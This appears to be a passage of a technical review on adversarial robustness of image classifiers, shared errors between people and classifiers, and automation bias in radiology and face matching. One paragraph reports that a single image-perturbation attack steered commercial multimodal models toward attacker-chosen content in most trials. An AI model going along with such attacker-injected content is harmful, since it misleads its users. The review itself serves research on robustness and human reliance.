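Zimmerli and colleagues did not test hidden changes calculated from a classifier's gradients. The usual defence against those is adversarial training, in which developers attack the classifier while it is still learning. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, extended the method from small problems to ImageNet. The common modern version, which Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, also use, works as follows:

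1. Take a batch of labelled pictures and look for the worst change to each one within the limit, using ten steps of projected gradient descent from a random starting change.
2. Adjust the classifier's parameters to lower the loss on the changed pictures, keeping their original labels.
3. Repeat with the next batch, calculating new attacks each time, because the classifier has changed and its weak points may have moved.

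If θ stands for all the parameters, training searches for the θ that minimises

average over pictures of [the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

Ordinary training minimises the same average without the maximum. Training on attacked images takes more computation because it has to search for that maximum, and each step of the search needs its own gradient. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a ten-step search multiplies the computation in each round of training by about nine.

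A one-step attack would take much less computation, but the classifier can learn to defeat that attack without becoming robust in general. Kurakin and colleagues noticed that some of their classifiers did better on attacked pictures than on unaltered ones. The attack used the correct label to calculate each change, so the change contained information about the label, and the classifier learned to use that information.

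*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that training on one form of the one-step attack produced a CIFAR-10 classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 84.41% and a robust accuracy of 0%. The same design trained on a ten-step attack reached 85.53% and 53.70%. Because the two classifiers are almost equally accurate on unaltered pictures, a developer who didn't run a strong attack could easily miss the failure.

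A better one-step method in the same comparison reached a robust accuracy of 49.72%. But fast training can still be unreliable. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that a leading fast method collapsed in about half of its runs. With the paper's safeguard, none of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, and robust accuracy averaged 50.45%.

### The best results and their cost

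RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended classifiers by accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 models with undefended classifiers. The table gives the most robust model on each test. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories.

| Test and limit on the change | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same model | Best undefended model, ordinary accuracy |
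|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

These are large gains over the 0% that Salvatore and colleagues measured for an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. But attacks within the limit still defeat the best model on about a quarter of CIFAR-10 pictures and more than a third of ImageNet pictures, even though the ImageNet limit is half as large. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so researchers may have published better results elsewhere.

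The last two columns exaggerate how much adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, because the best undefended models often have different designs and sometimes more training data. Bunzel therefore compared each defended model with an undefended one of the same or a similar design. The defended models' ordinary accuracy was lower by an average of 7.59 points on CIFAR-10 with the L∞ limit and 8.52 points on ImageNet. In the best case on ImageNet, the defended model was 0.39 points more accurate than its undefended counterpart.

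The most robust ImageNet model mislabels about 21 of every 100 ordinary pictures, compared with 9 for the best undefended model. Unless the system is under attack, people who rely on the robust model will therefore see more wrong answers, and this loss of accuracy may matter more to them than the protection against attacks.

All four of the top models combine adversarial training with a method from *MeanSparse* (2024) that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. A defence like this can look stronger than it is if the standard attacks are poorly suited to it, so *MeanSparse* also tests the method against an attack designed to get around it. On a small CIFAR-10 classifier, this attack lowered accuracy further than the standard attack had, but the paper reports that the method still gave a significant gain.

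Commercial systems remain vulnerable to hidden changes too. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report an average success rate of 77.1% against ten commercial models that accept both pictures and text, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. An attack counted as successful if it steered the model towards content the attacker had chosen, so the figure isn't comparable with the rates for visible alterations.

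### A possible ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues asked in 2024 whether more computing power would eventually solve the problem for CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures, which they made with image generators. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack. For synthetic pictures of perfect quality, it has the form

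loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the collection grow, but E remains however large they become. Converted into accuracy, the formula predicts a ceiling near 90%.

They also used the fit to help choose an efficient balance between network size and data. Their best network reached a robust accuracy of 73.71% and an ordinary accuracy of 93.68%, the highest robust accuracy on this test at the time. Training it took more than 10^21 calculations. They estimated that reaching human performance in the same way would take about 10^30 calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the day.

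They then checked whether the pictures themselves caused the ceiling. AutoAttack had defeated their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions and said whether their confidence was high or low. The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four got it right, or if one person got it right with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed their original category. In 39% of those, or about 280 pictures, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. For example, the people and the network might both label an attacked picture of a horse as the same other animal.

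The test counts a classifier as wrong both when it calls a clear panda a gibbon and when it gives a new answer for a picture that now looks like something else, though these are different kinds of mistake. Removing the invalid pictures, meaning those that now look like something else, raised the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, so they account for only part of the gap.

The human evidence for a ceiling is weaker than it looks. The average human accuracy of 90.46% over all 10,000 attacked pictures is very close to the predicted ceiling, but it assumes that people would have labelled 7,371 of them perfectly, and nobody tested them on those. The three people tested also belonged to the research team, and pictures of 32 × 32 pixels are hard to recognise even before an attack. The attacks did make the pictures harder for people, whose average accuracy on the 2,629 tested pictures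 was 25% lower for the attacked versions than for the originals.

The two figures near 90% also involve different attacks. The formula predicts how well a much better network would do against attacks calculated on that network, whereas the people saw attacks calculated on the existing one. AutoAttack might produce more or fewer pictures that mislead people if it were run on a better network. The study gives good reason to doubt that 100% is the right target for this test, but it does not establish 90% as the right target.

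### Does robustness carry over?

Training on one kind of alteration can protect a classifier against similar ones. In a further experiment, Zimmerli and colleagues continued training three ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet pictures, half of them covered by a polygon mask. New masks made of five-sided and twenty-sided polygons then had attack success rates below 16% against the retrained classifiers, compared with 38.7% and 46.8% against an ordinary ResNet-50. The protection did not extend to masks in new colours, although a person would hardly regard a change of colour as a new problem.

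Robustness to hidden changes may be similarly narrow. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compared people with four classifiers adversarially trained on ImageNet. The study used an image generator to search for pictures that one classifier confidently put in one category, such as lion, and another confidently put in a different one, such as race car. The pictures contained no hidden changes, and there were no original photographs to compare them with. Sixty people each saw 168 of the 1,008 pictures and chose between the two categories for each.

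Each of the four classifiers matched individual people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The most common answer among the other participants matched those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' figures are low partly because every choice agreed with one of the two classifiers and contradicted the other, so the average over all four had to be about 50%. People could still have consistently sided with one classifier, but they didn't.

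Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures, which avoids this difficulty. These classifiers agreed with individual people on 67.3% of choices on average, whereas people agreed with one another on 81.3%. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs, because the pictures came from a search for disagreement. The results also don't rule out some benefit from adversarial training. In an earlier experiment with simpler pictures, which Reznik and colleagues cite, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained classifier when it disagreed with an ordinary one.

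## Do people share classifiers' errors before they have relied on them?

People and classifiers make some of the same mistakes even before people have seen the classifiers' answers, so a study of adoption has to subtract this starting overlap. On most tests, the overlap is larger than chance would produce but smaller than the overlap between two people, although a few recent models have matched the overlap between people on one set of pictures. The small changes that make adversarial images fool a classifier usually make people who haven't seen its answer only slightly more likely to make the same mistake.

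### Errors on the same pictures

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 classifiers trained on ImageNet, using error consistency (κ), where 0 is chance level. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. In the largest test, ten people and all the classifiers labelled 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a dog with a clock's texture. The shape counted as the right answer.

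The average κ between two people was 0.331. Between people and ResNet-50 it was 0.068, and between people and AlexNet, a network from 2012, it was slightly higher at 0.080. CORnet-S, whose developers had modelled it on the primate visual system, had a κ of 0.066 with people but 0.711 with ResNet-50. ResNet-50's errors were therefore a much better guide than a person's to which pictures CORnet-S would get wrong.

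These pictures probably exaggerate the difference, because their shapes and textures conflict. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) report in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* that when people name either the shape or the texture, they name the shape 96% of the time, whereas a ResNet-50 does so 21% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers made more human-like errors on silhouettes, which have no texture, but found no such trend on the mixed pictures or on line drawings.

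Differences in accuracy also limit κ. On the silhouettes, people were right 75% of the time and the classifiers 54% of the time on average. At those accuracies, κ cannot exceed about 0.56, however much the errors overlap. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes the low agreement between people and models in this research at least partly to such differences. Two people are usually closer in accuracy than a person and a classifier, so, as Klein and colleagues point out, one would expect a higher κ between people from the outset.

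### Models that come closer to people

Jaini and colleagues turned image generators into classifiers. They added noise to a picture and had the generator reconstruct it once for each category, guided by a phrase such as "a bad photo of a dog". The classifier's answer was the category whose reconstruction was closest to the original. They tested the classifiers on model-vs-human, a collection of 17 sets of distorted or restyled pictures with 85,120 responses from 90 people. Imagen, a generator from Google, had an average κ of 0.31 with people, compared with 0.26 for ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer trained to classify pictures.

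Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, found that Imagen's κ could be explained by how it shrinks each picture to 64 × 64 pixels before classifying it, which removes fine detail. When they removed fine detail from the pictures they gave to OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP, its κ rose above Imagen's without retraining. This explanation is simpler than another possible one, that learning to generate pictures leads a model to process them more as people do.

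| Compared with people on model-vs-human | Average κ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Other people | 0.43 | 72% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 72% |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 75% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, original pictures | 0.28 | 78% |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.21 | 56% |

ResNet-50 scores higher here than in the 2020 test, probably because this average covers many kinds of pictures, not only those in which shape and texture conflict.

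Blurring lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to exactly the human average, so part of the gain may come from that closer match. Wolff and colleagues give more weight to blurring's resemblance to human vision. When a picture appears for only 200 milliseconds, the eye and early visual system pass on little of its fine detail. A filter based on measurements of human sensitivity to detail raised OpenCLIP's κ to 0.365, almost as much as the best blur did.

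If this explanation is right, the overlap partly depends on how long people look. Participants in model-vs-human saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern that cut off further processing. Someone checking wildlife photographs can look as long as they like. Wolff and colleagues expect people with more time to make fewer mistakes, and a larger share of those mistakes to be lapses of attention or slips of the hand. There would be no particular reason to expect a classifier to make the same ones.

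The smaller differences in the table may not be real. When Klein and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for 52 models on the same collection, each model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, but the gap between people and models remained.

Some newer models may have closed that gap, at least for silhouettes. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes for which ten people's answers were already public. The average κ between two people was 0.489. Four commercial models matched or exceeded it, led by Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest values were between 0.54 and 0.59. These models still aren't more typical of people than people are, because each model was compared with the whole group, and the most typical of the ten people scored 0.616 against the other nine.

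The order of the leading models is uncertain because there were only 80 pictures. Agreement between pairs of people also varied widely, from κ = 0.150 to κ = 0.812.

Higher accuracy did not reliably make a model's errors more like people's. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the people, but 30 of those had a κ below the human level, with a median of 78% of that level. Two equally accurate models can therefore share quite different numbers of errors with their future users.

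### The same wrong answer

κ does not show whether a person gives the machine's particular wrong answer. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, measured this separately. They took the pictures that two observers both got wrong and examined how often the two gave the same wrong label.

They expected the result to depend on how difficult the pictures were for people, so they put 65 combinations of distortion and strength from model-vs-human on a single scale. If p is a person's accuracy, let l = log(p / (1 − p)). The score of a distortion is

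Δ = (average l on distorted pictures − average l on undistorted pictures) / s

where s is the standard deviation of l on undistorted pictures. A score of −2 means that the distortion lowers l by twice the normal spread between people. This makes it possible to compare blur with reduced contrast, for example, although the two have no common unit.

On moderately difficult pictures, people's errors overlapped more with one another's than with the models'. But when a person and a model were both wrong, several models gave the person's wrong label nearly as often as another person did. Xu and colleagues explain this with "false leads", in which a distortion hides the right category and also suggests a particular wrong one. For example, almost everyone might mistake a blurred bear for a dog, and so might a classifier.

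As the distortions grew stronger, misleading cues became rarer and people's errors varied more from person to person. The overlap between people's errors and those of convolutional networks fell almost to zero under strong blur and strong noise. Vision transformers and models that combine images with language kept more overlap with people. Under the strongest distortions people were only guessing, so agreement there is uninformative.

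Xu and colleagues conclude that no model came close to agreeing with people as much as people agree with each other. This is compatible with the silhouette result, because they tested older networks and openly available models such as CLIP, on many more kinds of distortion.

False leads are the most troublesome kind of shared error for a study of adoption, because a person who has never seen the classifier's output gives the same wrong answer as the classifier on the same kind of picture. From the answers alone, an experimenter could not tell this person from someone who had adopted the error.

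### Classifiers resemble one another more than they resemble people

People and classifiers also share some errors on ordinary photographs, though such pictures leave less room for misleading cues. Liu and colleagues used the small pictures of CIFAR-10 with three sets of labels from online workers, which were correct for 81.9% to 82.8% of the pictures. Thirteen classifiers learned from 40,000 pictures with the workers' labels, including the mistakes, and then labelled 10,000 others. All of them were more accurate than the workers, at 84.5% to 90.0%.

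When two classifiers were both wrong, they tended to make the same mistake. People agreed less on their mistakes, which clearly differed from the classifiers' mistakes. Liu and colleagues then trained classifiers on labels from different workers and, in another test, used different network designs. The classifiers still resembled one another more than they resembled people, so neither identical labels nor a common design can fully explain the similarity. Another possible reason is that they all learned from the same collection of pictures.

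The classifiers' confidence was a poor guide to where people would go wrong. When a classifier's confidence rose by 10 percentage points, its accuracy rose by about 10 points, while human accuracy rose by about 1. Human difficulty was a better guide to both human and classifier accuracy. Pictures that people took a long time to label, or disagreed about, were harder for both people and classifiers.

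In a study of adoption, people would start with a high error rate on pictures of this second kind, which are hard for them too. Pictures that classifiers regularly get wrong but people find easy would be more promising. Unaided people would make few errors on them, so any increase after they used a classifier would stand out.

### Adversarial images shown to people without advice

Adversarial images seem to be an extreme case of pictures that are hard for classifiers and easy for people. Several experiments have tested whether these images also mislead people.

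*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports experiments in which people had only a short time to look at each picture. An alteration might increase people's errors just by making the picture harder to see, as ordinary noise would. To test for this, the researchers included pictures for which both available answers were wrong, and altered each picture towards one of the two answers. Suppose the picture shows a car and the only options are "dog" and "sheep". If the alteration only made the picture harder to see, people should choose each answer about half the time.

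People chose the answer targeted by the attack significantly more than half the time in all three groups of categories. The researchers had calculated the alterations on convolutional networks, so something in those patterns affected people too. They also report that adversarial images raised people's error rate. This result is closer to a shared mistake than a choice between two wrong answers is, but it comes from people who had little time to look.

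In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), people guessed how a machine would label various images, including patterns like television static, collages of features, handwritten digits, natural photographs and three-dimensional objects. Their guesses reliably agreed with the machine's labels for every type of image. The paper interprets this as a sign that people and machines give weight to some of the same features, or at least that people can do so when they try.

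People can anticipate a classifier's error without making it themselves. A person can see that a pattern of black and yellow stripes isn't a school bus and still guess that a program will call it one. This ability might protect people who use classifiers, because they are more likely to catch a mistake they can predict.

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) argues that people agreed with classifiers less than earlier work had suggested. On reanalysis, the agreement was weak and varied widely between participants and images. The remaining agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, helped by the small number of answers on offer. For a striped pattern that a classifier labels "school bus", that label is an easy choice if the alternative is "teapot", but not if the alternatives include "taxi" and "bee".

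Five new experiments supported this criticism. Agreement between people and the network depended on which images the researchers selected, which answers they offered, how they made the images and which pictures the network was trained on. When these factors were controlled, agreement fell almost to chance. Even when several networks had confidently given an image the same label, people seldom chose that label.

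An adversarial attack can make a network label an elephant as a clock by changing a photograph so slightly that a person might dismiss the change as a harmless flaw. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that such changes also biased people's choices, even when people could look for as long as they wanted. Brief viewing therefore can't fully explain the earlier effect.

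These findings conflict less than they seem to. The 2020 experiments mainly tested whether people give an image the same label as a network does, and people rarely did. The experiments with altered photographs tested for a small shift across many choices, which can exist even if hardly anyone would call the elephant a clock.

Attacks on highly robust classifiers are a partial exception. Bartoldson and colleagues found that some of these attacks lead people to the same wrong answer as the network.

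*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) examined a diagnostic model and human readers using adversarial mammograms. A radiologist may miss an alteration and still make the right diagnosis, or notice something odd and still be misled, so the share of altered images that radiologists detect doesn't show whether they make the model's error. To test that, radiologists would have to diagnose the original and altered versions without the model's advice. They would share the error if their diagnoses shifted in the same direction as the model's.

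### A choice slightly above chance

A forced choice can reveal an influence that people would never notice in themselves. Suppose that an alteration fully determines a person's answer on a share s of trials, and that the person guesses between two options on the rest. The targeted answer will then come up at a rate of

p = s + (1 − s) / 2

so s = 2p − 1. If people choose the targeted answer 55% of the time, the alteration decides only 10% of the choices on this model. The same 55% could also come from a very slight bias on every trial, and the rate alone cannot distinguish between the two.

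The person doesn't have to see the wrong object in either case. When both options are wrong, someone who clearly sees a car still has to answer "dog" or "sheep". Nothing favours either option, so the person is very close to their decision criterion, the amount of evidence at which they switch from one answer to the other. A faint trace of fur-like texture could determine which one they choose. If "car" were also an option, the same trace would probably make no difference.

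Statistical significance adds little here, because a large enough experiment can detect a tiny bias. With 100 independent choices at chance level, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a rate of 52% is indistinguishable from guessing. With 10,000 choices, the standard error falls to half a point and 52% is clearly above chance, although the bias is still only 2 points.

Guessing causes a similar problem when there are more options. If people must choose among ten categories, someone who recognises nothing will be right about 10% of the time. A score of 19% would then mean that someone recognised the image on only about 10% of trials. The test interface in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) has a "Cannot tell" button beside its ten category buttons, so that people who see nothing recognisable don't have to guess.

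Better evidence of misperception would be people confidently giving the machine's wrong answer even when they have time to look and can choose the right one. The experiments with small changes to photographs provide much weaker evidence. They show that human and machine vision respond to some of the same faint patterns, so the overlap in their errors is not exactly zero even before people rely on classifiers.

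### Why a study of adoption needs an unaided group

Even a moderate κ can make it look as if a person has adopted a classifier's errors. Suppose that a person and a classifier are each right on 75% of 1,000 pictures, and that the person has never seen the classifier's answers. If κ is 0.37, the value for OpenCLIP with blurred pictures, they will both be wrong on about 132 pictures, compared with about 63 if their errors were independent. The person will then be wrong on 53% of the pictures that the classifier gets wrong, but on only 16% of those it gets right.

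An unaided group would produce the same two figures, which would show that the classifier had changed nothing. If κ were 0.07, close to the value for ResNet-50 on the pictures that mix shape and texture, the error rates would be 30% and 23%, so the false appearance of adoption would be weaker but still present.

Published values of κ cannot replace the unaided group, because the overlap in errors varies with the model, the kind of distortion and probably the viewing time, and agreement on adversarial images varies with the answer choices. The unaided group therefore has to see the same pictures for the same length of time and choose from the same answers as the people who have used the classifier.

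## Do people follow a wrong classification while it is on the screen?

People often follow a wrong classification while it is on the screen. In experiments with mammograms, brain scans and pairs of faces, many people gave worse answers when a program misled them than when they worked alone. The effect ranges from a few percentage points to more than thirty, depending on the person's experience and the kind of mistake the program makes. Correct advice usually makes people more accurate, so accepting the program's answers can help on most images and do harm on the few it gets wrong.

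### When the program misses something

Some breast-screening centres use software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms (breast X-rays). Readers are supposed to study each mammogram before checking these marks, called prompts. If they worked that way, the software could only help them find more cancers, and a missing prompt would do no harm.

In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues gave 20 British film readers 60 sets of mammograms, half of which showed cancer. They chose the cases so that the software failed on 20 of the 30 cancers, either placing no prompt or placing prompts only in the wrong areas. On average, the readers recalled 52% of the women with cancer for further tests. To check whether the cancers were simply hard to see, the researchers showed the same films without prompts to 19 other readers.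 The second group found significantly more of the cancers, and the gap was widest for those the software had failed to prompt.

Alberdi and colleagues couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. But 12 of the 20 aided readers were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 unaided ones. The others were mostly radiographers and breast clinicians, who had lower qualifications, so if anything one would expect the aided group to do better.

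*Automation bias in action*, a more recent study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, tested ten readers from the British screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammography cases alone, then read the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI program. The program missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the program to 39% with it. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported these results in July 2026, in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

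The program also placed false prompts on 14 normal mammograms, but these did not mislead the readers in the same way. The share of these mammograms that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. In one example, the program marked three places on a normal mammogram with suspicion scores between 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it when working alone, but only two did with the program. The readers may have taken the low scores as reassurance, in which case they were still following the program.

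The readers may also have become less willing to recall anyone by the second round, which would produce both more missed cancers and fewer false alarms. Because everyone worked alone first, the design can't rule this out, and following the classifier may account for less than the full 32-point fall.

### Wrong ratings, false alarms and experience

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, tested explicit wrong answers rather than missing prompts, which readers have to interpret for themselves. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting findings in breast images. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were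 wrong.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, used a commercial program that flags possible brain aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessel walls. Nine radiologists examined 20 scans with and without the program, at least four weeks apart. The program raised a false alarm on ten of the scans. The table shows how often Dratsch's radiologists gave the correct rating, and how often Kim's were certain that there was no aneurysm at the site of a false alarm.

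| Experience | Dratsch and colleagues: correct suggestion | Dratsch and colleagues: wrong suggestion | Kim and colleagues: no program | Kim and colleagues: false alarm shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

According to Diagnostic Imaging, Dratsch's study did not include reading without AI, so its figures compare wrong advice with right advice. If right advice raised accuracy, the figures overstate the harm of wrong advice. An incorrect rating also doesn't always mean the reader followed the AI, since a reader could reject its suggestion and choose another wrong category. But accuracy fell by 37 to 60 points, which is hard to explain unless many readers followed the wrong suggestions.

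Experienced readers were less influenced by wrong classifications in the first study and apparently not influenced at all in the second. Kim's groups had only three radiologists each, so the study could easily have missed an effect on experts. The difference between the tasks may also matter. A false alarm marks one particular vessel, and an expert can look there and recognise a harmless loop, which caused five of the ten false alarms. A BI-RADS rating is a judgement about the whole finding, and there is less to check it against.

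The false alarms in Kim's study raised radiologists' suspicion more than they produced wrong diagnoses. A radiologist who moved from "certainly not present" to "likely not present" still answered correctly, and the nine radiologists correctly cleared 79% of healthy patients overall, with or without the program. But the least experienced radiologists recommended a follow-up MRI scan in 21 of their 30 ratings of false-alarm cases, compared with 9 without the program. A false alarm can therefore lead a radiologist to recommend an extra scan without fully believing the program.

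### Advice with a systematic bias

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested models with a systematic bias, which is closer to the kind of error a person could later adopt. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that 457 clinicians in 13 American states took part. They read nine case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

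A standard model with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline, according to a summary by Patient Safety Learning (2023). A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce that drop. The clinicians also had information about the patients' symptoms, so other evidence about a case doesn't necessarily protect people from a biased prediction.

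### A change in the decision criterion

A wrong label could make people see less, or it could change only what they conclude from what they see. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) separated these effects in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*. They asked volunteers whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, and analysed the answers of 343 people on 12 difficult pairs. A control group saw only the photographs. The others also saw the label "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to either a computer or a human. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw "same person" and half saw "different people", so the labels were right half the time and gave no useful information.

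| The photographs show | Errors with no label | Errors with the right label | Errors with the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person | 30% | 28% | 34% |
| Different people | 19% | 17% | 25% |

Let H be the share of same-person pairs that people call "same", and F the share of different-person pairs that they also call "same". The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Signal detection theory then gives two measures:

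sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Sensitivity (d′) measures how well people can tell matching pairs of faces from non-matching ones. The criterion (c) measures how much similarity they require before they answer "same". Labels that drew attention away from the faces should lower d′, whereas labels that only biased the decision should change c and leave d′ the same.

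Without labels, sensitivity (d′) was 1.39 and the decision criterion (c) was 0.16. With the label "different people", d′ was almost unchanged at 1.38 and c rose to 0.27. With "same person", d′ was slightly lower at 1.24, although the margins of error overlap, and c fell to 0.05. The labels mainly changed the decision criterion, and there is no clear sign that people looked less carefully.

Howard and colleagues describe the change as a full step on their seven-point scale, for instance from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat certain this is the same person", but that applies only near the middle of the scale. The average answer moved by 0.39 points, so the labels probably mattered most to people who were undecided.

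Whether a label came from a person or a computer made no measurable difference to its effect, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify a face (18%) than said they distrusted computers' (8%). Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a response to any answer that someone sees before deciding.

### Why do people accept the wrong answer?

Looking less is still a plausible reason that people follow a wrong classification when they have to search a large image. In a 2025 eye-tracking study of mammography, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists with AI support detected cancer more accurately, and they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Looking less at the rest of the breast would be a disadvantage if the program left the cancer unmarked.

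The ten British readers looked slightly less at cases where the program had missed a cancer. AuntMinnie reports that their rate of fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot, fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second (about 6%), and the average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds (about 4%). The share of cancers they found fell by almost half. Less looking therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole loss, although the averages could hide a few cases in which a reader never looked at the cancer.

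Faster reading is an ambiguous sign too. In Kim's study, the program cut the average reading time from 179 to 136 seconds. The most experienced radiologists also read about 36 seconds faster, although the false alarms did not change how often they confidently ruled out an aneurysm. They may have spent less time on vessels the program had left unmarked. Kim and colleagues chose the scans to study false alarms, so their results provide little evidence about how much harm a shorter search would do when the program misses an aneurysm.

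A second explanation is that people give the machine's answer too much weight compared with what they have seen. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) tested face matching in a way that rules out the possibility that people follow the machine because they look less at the faces. Their 129 participants saw each of 78 pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and gave a first answer after the faces disappeared. They then saw the answer of a simulated face-recognition system and could change their own.

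The system was wrong on 6 of the 78 pairs. On these pairs, participants' accuracy fell by 31% to 45% in relative terms between their first and final answers, depending on how long they had seen the faces. They had already finished looking at the faces when they got the advice, so it must have changed how they used what they remembered.

Whether they gave the system too much weight is less obvious. Hua and colleagues had told them, truthfully, that it was right on 92.3% of pairs. Even when participants answered "definitely", their first answers were right only 73.9% of the time. Suppose that the two sources err independently and disagree about a pair. The odds that the system is the one that is right are then

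(0.923 × 0.261) / (0.077 × 0.739) ≈ 4.2

A participant who wanted to be right as often as possible would have accepted the system's answer every time, including the six times it was wrong. So following a wrong answer can be reasonable. In Howard's experiment, by contrast, the labels were right only half the time, so the volunteers should have ignored them, though they had no way of knowing this.

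People are also more likely to follow a wrong classification when they are unsure of their own answer. When the system was wrong, Hua's participants switched to its answer on 33% of the pairs where their first answer had been a guess, 15.4% where they had answered "probably" and 6.7% where they had answered "definitely". These percentages include pairs on which the participant already agreed with the system and could not switch, so the rates among people who started with the right answer were higher.

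People should then follow a classifier more when the images are harder. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that an algorithm's answers had more influence when the faces were masked (*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*). The effect of time pressure is less clear. Hua's participants changed more answers when they had seen the faces for only two seconds, but they weren't significantly more likely to accept the system's errors. The experiment included only two errors for each viewing time, so it could easily have missed a difference.

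People can also go along with a program they don't believe. Two radiologists in Kim's study said they would feel compelled to follow up the program's findings because of possible legal consequences, even if they doubted that there was an aneurysm. The program would then change what they did without changing what they saw or thought, and this effect would probably stop once there was no recorded finding to answer for.

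### Right advice, and right advice that people reject

Most of these experiments contain far more wrong advice than a good program would give in ordinary use. When advice is mostly right, people tend to benefit. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), 41 clinicians classified skin lesions into seven categories, and help from an AI model raised their accuracy from 69% to 80%. The gain was 17% for the least competent clinicians and 6% for the most competent. The model alone was right 81% of the time, so the clinicians it helped did no better than the model itself.

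In another study of skin lesions, however, Philipp Tschandl and colleagues found in 2020 that clinicians with AI support were more accurate than either the clinicians or the AI alone, according to the review *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*. *Man, Machine, or Both?*, a 2026 commentary, notes that less experienced readers gained the most.

The people who gain most from a program may also be the ones it misleads most. In Kim's study, the least experienced radiologists found 69% of aneurysms without the program and 100% with it. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, but there were so few cases that this drop could be due to chance.

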